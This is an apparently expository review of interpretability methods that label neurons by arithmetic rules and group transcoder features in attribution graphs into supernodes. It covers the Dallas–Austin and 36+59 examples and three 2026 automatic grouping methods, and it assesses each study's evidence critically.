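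Patching every neuron in every format would be slow, so the search had two stages. The first used attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the outcome changes with that activation. This selected 2,000 candidates per layer. The second stage patched those candidates and kept 200 per layer. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were on the lists for all three formats, about a quarter of the 3,200 on each list. Three random lists of that length would share about one neuron.

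Naganna and colleagues then set all MLP neurons in the later layers, except the shared ones, to their average activations. The shared neurons brought faithfulness close to that of the full model, though more gradually for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the results concern only the last part of the computation.

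Naganna and colleagues collected arithmetic problems that the model solved in Python or as word problems but got wrong in symbolic notation. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, at the last token only. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the successful run was a word problem, but results were more erratic when it was in Python. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost no errors.

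They conclude that most failures come from different activations in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repair shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in either format, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the error. In these layers a successful run is already producing its answer, and many of the shared neurons promote that answer directly, so copying their activations may just copy the answer. The error could start earlier, for example in attention heads that bring the wrong numbers to the last position.

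### Whether a neuron keeps its label

Naganna and colleagues also ran the arithmetic classifier on the shared neurons separately in each format. This tests the labels better than a good fit on one format does. Some neurons will match a rule by accident, and others may respond to the prompt's layout and only seem to follow a rule about numbers. Such matches should mostly disappear when the format changes but the arithmetic stays the same.

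Naganna and colleagues compared families of rules, such as "range of the result" or "remainder of an operand". The table gives the share of neurons with exactly the same families in all three formats. It also gives the average overlap between two formats, which is the number of families a neuron has in both divided by the number it has in either. For comparison, they shuffled the labels among the neurons. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

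| Operator | Same families in all formats | Same, after shuffling | Overlap between two formats | Overlap, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 54% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 24% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20% | 2% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 25% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Agreement is far above chance for every operator, so the labels capture something stable. But for operators other than addition, about three quarters of the neurons or more gain or lose at least one family when the format changes. The high overlap for multiplication is partly due to chance, since shuffled labels reach 0.57. Agreement is lower in the smaller models. In the smallest, only 36% of addition neurons and 8% of subtraction neurons keep exactly the same families.

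Matching a neuron's family of rules across formats is also easier than matching its exact rule. A neuron labeled "result between 150 and 180" in symbolic prompts and "result between 400 and 450" in Python would count as a perfect match because both rules are ranges. Changing the format can't expose errors that come from the list of rules itself. If the list has no rule for multiples of 4, a neuron that responds only to them could be labeled "even" in all three formats.

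Rules about the result seem to carry over better than rules about the operands. For addition, the number of labels in each of the three largest result families differs by less than 7% between symbols and the other formats. Labels for the range of an operand fall from 167 in symbols to 96 in Python. This may be because the formats present the operands differently but all end in the same kind of answer.

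Labels carry over less well between operators and models. When Du and colleagues applied their steering method to subtraction, they adjusted 150 neurons per digit instead of 50 and changed the last digit as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 81% for addition. They suspect that subtraction needs a different set of rules. Steering addition succeeded in 49% of cases in Llama3.2-3B and 42% in Llama3-70B.

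### Rules for ordinary text

Few studies outside arithmetic and board games sort units by rule, and most of these studies are narrow. Arora and colleagues gave Llama an antonym task in several languages and scored each neuron by how well it separated one language from the rest. Several neurons separated Arabic perfectly, but no single neuron controlled the output language. Many neurons may have a narrower function, such as producing one part of speech in one language, in which case the label "Arabic" would be too broad.

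*Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) describes a neuron in a multiple-choice arithmetic task whose ten lowest activations all came from multiplication problems that one could answer from the last digit alone. The neuron seems to follow this shortcut, but ten examples are too few to show how consistently it does so.

A more developed attempt concerns attention heads. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs in GPT-2 small and derived rules for the resulting features from the model's weights. They describe three kinds:

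- A skip-gram rule promotes an output after two items with a gap between them. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule suppresses an output that would otherwise follow. If the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

About 100 skip-gram rules per feature describe most of the features well, though the fit is worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish a feature's strongest activations from cases where it was off. A list of 100 rules is also too long to be a good summary of one feature, so rules for text may themselves need grouping.

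Absence rules are easy to miss with any method that labels units by their strongest activations, because these rules have a visible effect only where the unit stays off. Friedman and colleagues found them in over a quarter of the features as early as the first layer. The arithmetic classifier also works from the prompts that activate each neuron most strongly, so it could label a neuron correctly and still miss the exceptions.

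## Grouping features by hand in attribution graphs

Rules such as "the result ends in 8" describe one unit at a time, across many inputs. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but it includes all the units that matter for one output token and the connections between them. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, a program draws the graph, and a researcher then sorts its features into supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on that prompt. The finished diagram may have only a dozen labeled boxes.

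### Drawing the graph

The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained has 30 million features and imitates the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. About 235 features are active on an average token. The imitation has a normalized error of about 22%, so the researchers build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt:

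1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from each earlier one. They also record the factors by which the model rescales its vectors.
2. They put the transcoder's features in place of the MLP layers and hold the recorded patterns and factors fixed.
3. Wherever the features' combined output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference as an "error node".

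The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The third step guarantees that, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a curve near one point but may depart from it elsewhere.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

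edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from the output of s to the input of t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The edges into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs and the errors. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that leads back to one stops there.

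Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and turn the inputs of each node into shares. If a node receives +3 from one feature and −1 from another, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If P is the table of all these shares, then the sum over paths of every length is

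B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where Pⁿ covers the paths with n steps and I is the identity matrix. B gives each node's total influence on the output. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of this influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Since the signs are gone at this stage, a feature that works against the answer can survive as easily as one that supports it.

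### Why hundreds of nodes remain

A typical pruned graph has hundreds of nodes and can have tens of thousands of edges. Pruning more makes the graph smaller but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs with 236, 55 and 27 nodes. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58.

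Many of the remaining nodes are near-duplicates. One reason is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns many narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so "say 'during'" describes a collection of features, each of which covers some of the contexts. The graph also has a separate node for each token on which a feature is active, so one feature can produce several nodes on neighboring tokens.

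Transcoders that write to only one layer add another kind of repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can omit real steps. For example, it doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, as they do in the longer graph.

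### Choosing and connecting supernodes

To interpret a node, the researcher looks at the texts on which its feature is most active, the tokens the feature promotes, and the node's strongest edges. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, while those in late layers often promote one and get labels like "say Austin". Features in the middle layers usually take more work to interpret.

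The researcher then looks for features whose differences don't matter on this prompt. For example, an 18-layer research model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features at the word "Digital" respond to it in different contexts or with different capitalization. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one supernode because the acronym only needs the word's first letter and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

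The researchers have no fixed criterion for grouping features into supernodes. They group them by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their edges, depending on the claim they want to examine. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by output vectors or edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. Some members of a supernode can look odd on their own. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name.

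An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the members of the receiving group:

edge(S→T) = Σ fₜrₜ / Σ fₜ

For each member t of group T, rₜ is the share of its input that comes from group S, and fₜ is the share that comes from outside T. Suppose a "Texas" group has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 60% from "Dallas" features. The second gets half its input from the first and 20% from "Dallas". The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is the average of rₜ weighted by fₜ, which is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47. The unweighted average would be 0.4. Weighting by fₜ gives less influence to members that get most of their input from the rest of the group.

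### Suppressing and amplifying a group

The graph describes the corrected copy, so researchers need to test separately whether it also holds for the original model. They steer the original model by multiplying all the features in a supernode by the same factor, then measure how the other supernodes and the output change. A negative factor reverses the group's contribution. Suppressing a supernode labeled "Texas" should make "Austin" less likely without affecting features that promote capitals in general.

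A cross-layer feature can write to several layers, so adding its changed output at each one could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there, a method they call constrained patching.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to produce the direct effects shown in the graph, because both depend on the same weights. The informative results are the effects several steps later, especially those on the model's output.

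The researchers also choose settings that favor visible effects. Setting a group's activations to zero often changes the output too little, so they usually multiply them by −1 or −2, and sometimes use much larger multipliers. Transcoder activations are never negative in normal use, so negative multipliers put the model in a state it wouldn't reach by itself. The researchers also usually try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. A successful test is therefore better evidence of what a group affects than of how much it matters.

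Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in the graphs. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. But disturbances in the copy and the original diverged over successive layers, which makes long chains in a graph less trustworthy than short ones.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku on many kinds of prompts. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorized a link between the two cities, or it may first work out that the state is Texas.

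They formed the main supernodes like this:

- "Capital" contains four features that respond most strongly to the exact word, along with others that respond to its equivalents in several languages.
- "Texas" contains features for various topics connected with the state, but none specific to Dallas or Austin.
- "Say a capital" contains features that promote the names of capitals. One member's top tokens look unrelated to capitals, but it often activates just before one.
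- "Say Austin" includes a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas. It belongs here because "Austin" is the token it promotes most.

In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". An edge also runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route through "Texas" and a shortcut that skips it.

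Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before running the interventions. Without intervention, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they multiplied the "Dallas" features by −2, the "Texas" features stopped activating and the top answers became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%). The model still named a state capital but the wrong one, as expected from the diagram. Suppressing the "say a capital" group produced answers that weren't capitals.

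A more demanding test replaced "Texas" with another place. The researchers took "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, for example, and activated them while suppressing "Texas". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Group added in place of "Texas" | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
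| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are strong evidence for the intermediate step, because general damage to the model would not turn "Austin" into five different correct capitals. Swapping in places that aren't US states took four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt. The swaps also test each group only as a whole, so they would not reveal a feature in the "Texas" group that contributed nothing.

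### Two paths for 36 + 59

The features for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" are easier to label because researchers can check each one on every problem of the same kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activation at the "=" sign. They drew the results as operand plots, which are like the activation maps Nikankin and colleagues made for neurons.

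The plots show three main kinds of feature. In the labels below, "_" stands for any digit and "~" for "approximately".

| Kind | Shape on the plot | On the last-digit path | On the approximate path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Stripes across one number's axis | add _9 | add ~57 |
| Lookup table | Separate points or patches | _6 + _9 | ~36 + ~60 |
| Sum | Diagonal lines | sum = _5 | sum ~92 |

Features for the last digit repeat their pattern every ten steps, while features for approximate size have blurred edges. The table shows each path in its own column. The feature "sum = _95" combines the two kinds of information shortly before the answer. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of intermediate precision.

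The lookup features are necessary because a feature can't recognize a sum in one step. Its input is a contribution p from the first number plus a contribution q from the second, plus a constant. For any such feature, the inputs on four problems must satisfy

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

because both sides contain p(1), p(2), q(3), q(4) and the constant twice. Suppose the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, so both inputs on the left are above zero. At least one input on the right must then be above zero too, and the feature will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model gets around this by first detecting particular pairs, such as a 6 and a 9 in the last place, and then combining the detectors whose pairs give the same result.

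Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. Multiplying the features for the final 6 in 36 by −1 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the fact that 9 + 9 also ends in 8, since suppressing the 9 gave 91 and not 92, which would have matched 6 + 6. Suppressing the approximate features for the two numbers did not affect the last-digit path.

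When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its reply instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

These features look much like the rules in a bag of heuristics, but the edges also show that some features use the outputs of others, so Ameisen and colleagues call this a "Graph of Heuristics". As with the Copenhagen features, though, the graph could be wrong about how many steps the model takes.

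The example also shows that labels can be unreliable without such a grid. When the researchers used only ordinary text, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for "sum = _5", because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. They made many errors of this kind on addition. Nobody can draw an operand plot for the concept of Texas, so similar mistakes in the Dallas graph would be much harder to find.

### What one graph leaves out

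Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping "inherently somewhat subjective". They don't measure how coherent their supernodes are and leave readers to judge. They also don't score the simplified diagrams for faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behavior a diagram explains, because they deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that only register that a prompt is about mathematics. *ADAG* (2026), which proposes an automatic method, similarly objects that it was unclear what properties a good supernode should have as long as people did all the grouping by hand.

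A supernode's label may also be wrong for another prompt. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in the state. The label leaves out the legal meaning because it is irrelevant to finding the state's capital, but that meaning could be the only part that matters in a question about Texas courts. A feature can also have two roles in one prompt. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer 9 and also contribute to the calculation that leads to 27.

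Some features keep their meaning in very different settings. The "_6 + _9" feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998.

A feature can be active on several related prompts but appear in only some of their pruned graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found 27 features in the groups they labeled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Feature splitting also makes graphs harder to compare, because two prompts may activate different narrow features that serve the same purpose.

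The method often gives no useful diagram. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. Some failures come from error nodes. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the model's refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although the answer sometimes depends on one feature having switched off another.

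Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model looked back at that word. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows that the model copied the letter "B" from the right option, but not how it recognized 1945 as correct.

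### Time, tools and changes since 2025

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Interventions can take longer. At that rate, a hundred prompts would take several weeks of full-time work, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism is general.

Shared software has made the rest of the process easier. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that draws and prunes the graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers can pin important nodes in its interface, group them into supernodes and label them. The page's web address stores these groups, so other people can open them and intervene on them. By default, the library recalculates features inside the patched layers instead of using constrained patching.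 This captures more knock-on effects but can also let errors build up. Researchers who test the same supernode with different settings could therefore get different results.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers the same kind of graph without programming. In August 2025, it added the ability to steer whole supernodes. Lin (2025) demonstrated this in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, using the Dallas prompt and Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing "Texas" changed the answer to "Albany", and adding a California feature changed it to "Sacramento". Finding the same intermediate step in a different company's model is reassuring, though this prompt is one of the most studied in the field.

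The main change in 2026 is that programs have begun to do the grouping. *ADAG* clusters features by their estimated influences across prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model sort short descriptions of the features, at a cost of roughly 5 to 60 cents a graph. Human experts still derive the final circuits in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to models that handle images as well as text.

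The treatment of attention in attribution graphs has changed less. Hanna and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream, but the graphs for vision-language models still hold attention patterns fixed.

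## Three automatic ways to group features in a graph

Three programs described in 2026 papers automate the slow work of grouping a graph's features. One groups features by what drives them and what they do to the output, another by how they respond to a handful of related prompts, and the third by a written description of the texts that activate them. All three teams tested their programs on questions such as "what is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which people had already drawn diagrams by hand.

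### Grouping by causal role

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues start from a set of prompts that ask Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing a given city, using cities from across the United States. They trace which MLP neurons contribute to the five most likely next tokens and drop any neuron that accounts for less than 0.5% of those tokens' combined logit. The method would also work with learned features instead of neurons.

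Arora and colleagues object that labels are usually based on activating texts and promoted tokens, which show only what happens near the token where the unit is active. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions at later tokens, and more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

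They therefore describe each neuron, on each prompt, by two lists of numbers:

input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to candidate answer j = m × ∂ℓⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for token i at the start of the model, ℓⱼ is the logit of candidate j, and the ∂ terms are gradients. As in an attribution graph, the program freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values on the prompt. A neuron involved in the Dallas question might have a large input attribution from "Dallas" and large output contributions to "Austin" and "Texas".

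The program then forms groups in four steps:

1. For each pair of neurons on each prompt, it computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions. This is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It does the same for their output contributions.
2. It replaces negative similarities with 0 and takes the harmonic mean, 2ac / (a + c), of the input similarity a and the output similarity c.
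3. It averages the result over all prompts on which both neurons survived pruning. If there are none, the pair gets 0.
4. It applies spectral clustering to the table S of averaged similarities. With D as the diagonal table of S's row totals, it computes L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2) and uses the eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues as coordinates. Neurons with strong links end up close together, and the standard k-means algorithm divides them into k groups.

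The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1. The ordinary mean of these similarities is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron raises the answers that the other lowers, their output similarity is negative and the pair gets a score of 0.

By Arora and colleagues' own criteria, members of a good group have similar profiles, and no group absorbs most of the neurons. Neurons with opposite effects should also be in different groups, because their effects would otherwise cancel when someone steers the group. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 14.4% for k-means applied directly to the two lists joined end to end.

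But k-means was a weak baseline. Its group sizes varied so much that one group must have held more than half of the neurons, so 14.4% may be close to the rate with no grouping. The better groups weren't sharply separated. Silhouette scores run from −1 to 1 and are high when units are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The better groups scored 0.07 when there were 16 of them and 0.19 when there were 64.

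To label a group, the program averages its members' profiles and has a language model describe them. Another model predicts the numbers from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. Arora and colleagues tried this on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt. Automatic descriptions of the inputs scored about the same as a human expert's (0.77 versus 0.78), and those of the outputs scored higher (0.81 versus 0.65). But the language model had 20 attempts at each description, and only the best counted, while the expert seems to have had one. The test also covers only the labels, because people had done the grouping.

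To test the full method, Arora and colleagues had the program sort the neurons from all the capitals questions into 64 groups, then set one group at a time to zero. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labeled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas" (93.4%), as if the model had found the state but not taken the last step. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels. Of the 25 groups they zeroed on this prompt, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or more, including one labeled "Hawaii Hilo", which has no obvious connection to the question.

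For Los Angeles, ablating "capital city first token" again made the model name the state, with 87.1% for "California". But ablating "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so the California group matters much less than the Texas group.

The labels are also less reliable than the groups. The paper labels one group "not[factual city answers]" in its ablation results but "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in its list of descriptions ("not" marks a group that suppresses something). In a rerun on the larger Qwen3 32B, a group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" clearly does more than its label suggests, since ablating it cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. In a more practical test, steering some of the groups made Llama much more or much less likely to give harmful medical advice in response to a known jailbreak.

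### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group the features of one graph by testing them on new prompts. They use Gemma 2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five "probe" prompts of similar form. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

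The probes help distinguish features that look alike on the original prompt. For example, one feature is most active on the final "is" of the original prompt, so it could be detecting that word. On the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", and by far most strongly on "the" just before "capital city". The program therefore classifies it as a feature that makes the model say "capital".

For each feature, the program reduces these responses to a short "signature". The signature records how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, how concentrated its activation is, and whether the peaks fall on content words or function words. Function words, such as "is" and "of", come from a fixed list of 87. The program then tries the following rules in order and stops at the first match.

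| Order | Role | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semantic dictionary | Peaks on one token in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other token | Active only on "iPhone" |
| 2 | Say X | Much stronger on function words than on content words, with at least 90% confidence, in layer 7 or later | Active just before "capital" |
| 3 | Relationship | Activation spread over much of the prompt (median concentration below 0.45) | Active on most words of a sentence about a capital |
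| 4 | Semantic concept | In layer 3 or earlier, or at least half its peaks on content words, or no large advantage for function words | Active on "Edward", "Hopper" and the title of one of his paintings |

Because the order of the rules matters, a diffuse feature in layer 2 gets the role "relationship" even though it also fits the rule for concepts. The concept rule is so broad that "concept" is partly a category for leftovers. Features that match no rule are left ungrouped.

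Birardi and Paulo found that the role assignments are fairly stable, since moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But the choice of four roles is coarse, because when they clustered the signatures without the rules, the best number of clusters was between 8 and 13 by several standard criteria.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program names a dictionary or concept feature after the content word that activates it most. For a "say X" feature, it looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens, forward from "is" and backward from "of". It drops features whose role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the probes.

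On the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". In a diagram on Neuronpedia for the same prompt, a person had put 21 features into five groups. The automatic groups carry 53% of the influence that flows from the prompt's tokens to the output, compared with 30% for the person's groups. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of the grouping, because the program kept over 20 times as many features and because moving a feature between groups would not change the percentage.

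### Swapping answers and choosing fair controls

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo ran a much larger version of the swaps that Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. For example, to turn a question about Georgia into one about Texas, they multiplied the features in the Georgia groups by −2 and added strongly amplified features from the Texas groups. The swap succeeded if the model's continuation included Austin. They let attention change, so frozen attention couldn't guarantee the result.

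Only the Dallas prompt had a published human grouping, so the comparison with people always used Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point.

| Texas features added | States for which the swap succeeded | Features added per swap |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 97 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4 |
| The 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 of 49 | 100 |
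| The human's features with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3 |

The main text calls the last row a random control, but an appendix explains that it uses the human's features with the group labels shuffled. This control is useful because the labels determine which features the program adds. The failures show that picking a few features from the right graph isn't enough.

A difference of two states is too small to rank the automatic groups above the human ones. The human groups needed far fewer features, so most of the 458 features are probably unnecessary for this swap. The comparison also covers only the Texas features, because in every row the automatic method chose the features to suppress, about 1,250 per state on average.

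Birardi and Paulo then used automatic groups on both sides, for all pairs of states and for three other kinds of question. Each kind involves three fields, which for capitals are the city, the state and the capital. A swap can use the groups for one, two or all three fields, which gives seven combinations. If the standard amplification of 20 failed, the program also searched for a better strength. In the "best setting" column, a pair counts as a success if any of these attempts worked.

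| Question | Pairs | Best setting | All fields, strength 20 | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

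The best-setting figures show that some intervention works, but not that anyone could have predicted which one. Part of the gap arises because leaving out the field named in the question usually helps. With only the book and author groups at strength 20, the success rate for books rises from 6.7% to 66.7%. With only the state and capital groups, the rate for states rises to 43.6%. The city and character groups seem to represent what the model has read more than what it should answer.

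The random sets test whether disturbing that many features is enough to change the answer. They have the same number of features in each layer as the labeled set but come from outside all the concept groups. To test whether influential features would work whatever their labels, the influence-matched sets take a graph's most influential features until their total influence equals that of the labeled set. Labeled groups did much better than both controls, except on paintings, where the influence-matched comparison covers only 56 pairs and the difference could be due to chance.

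Neither control matches the labeled set in both size and influence. The influence-matched sets contain fewer features, and the random sets probably have less influence. A better control would add the same number of features, with the same influence, for the wrong concept. The shuffled labels on the Dallas prompt come closest to this, with nearly as many features as the human groups but less than a third of their influence.

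The controls also had fewer attempts per pair. Birardi and Paulo tried three random sets or one influence-matched set at several strengths, compared with seven combinations for the labeled groups. In an earlier version of the Dallas test, they gave the 100 most influential features their automatic labels, which let the program try different subsets. This succeeded for 69% of states, compared with 12% when the same features were used as one undivided set. Extra attempts can't explain the labeled groups' whole advantage, because the shuffled labels had the same seven combinations and never worked.

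An appendix gives random sets a success rate of 4.6% on states before any search for a better strength, but the rate after the search is 0.7%. One of these numbers looks wrong, because a search should only add successes. The labeled groups have a much higher success rate than either.

The standard for success is also generous, because the target can appear anywhere in a short continuation. One swap between painters counted even though the new artist's first name reached only about 6% probability and the old one remained far more likely. In one failed swap, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from the founder of Microsoft to that of Oculus, but the model started to write "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. The "company" group evidently represented the product.

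These experiments also show why ablation alone is a poor test of a grouping. At the standard settings, random sets removed the original answer in 74–88% of pairs, depending on the kind of question. Labeled groups removed it in 38–93% of pairs, and less often than random sets for three of the four kinds of question.

### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would still be useful. They also study Gemma 2 2B, but with transcoders that write to a single layer. For each feature in a graph, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reads five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most, then writes a short description. The same model groups the descriptions in three phases:

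1. It reads the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new one.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that are in the wrong place.

The instructions include many decisions that a human would otherwise make. They require keeping features that represent Texas separate from those that make the model say "Texas", removing groups about grammar, and limiting names to five words. The method costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

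Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. In both of their tests, a language model reads a description of a group. In feature detection, it then has to pick the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. In text detection, it is given ten texts and has to pick the five that activate the group's members.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection |
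|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The scores for text detection are nearly equal. The program's large advantage in feature detection is hard to interpret, because the program groups features by their descriptions and the test then measures whether the descriptions match. People may group features for other reasons, such as shared edges in the graph.

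The wrong options could also favor the program, because they come from features that the grouping left out, and people grouped only about 34 features per graph. If a person's "Texas" group has five features and leaves out a dozen others about Texas, some of the "wrong" options will fit the description. That would help explain why the program's score rises from about 82% to 93% when it groups the whole graph instead of the top 200 features. The choice of judge matters less, since models from Google and Anthropic also scored the automatic groups higher on feature detection.

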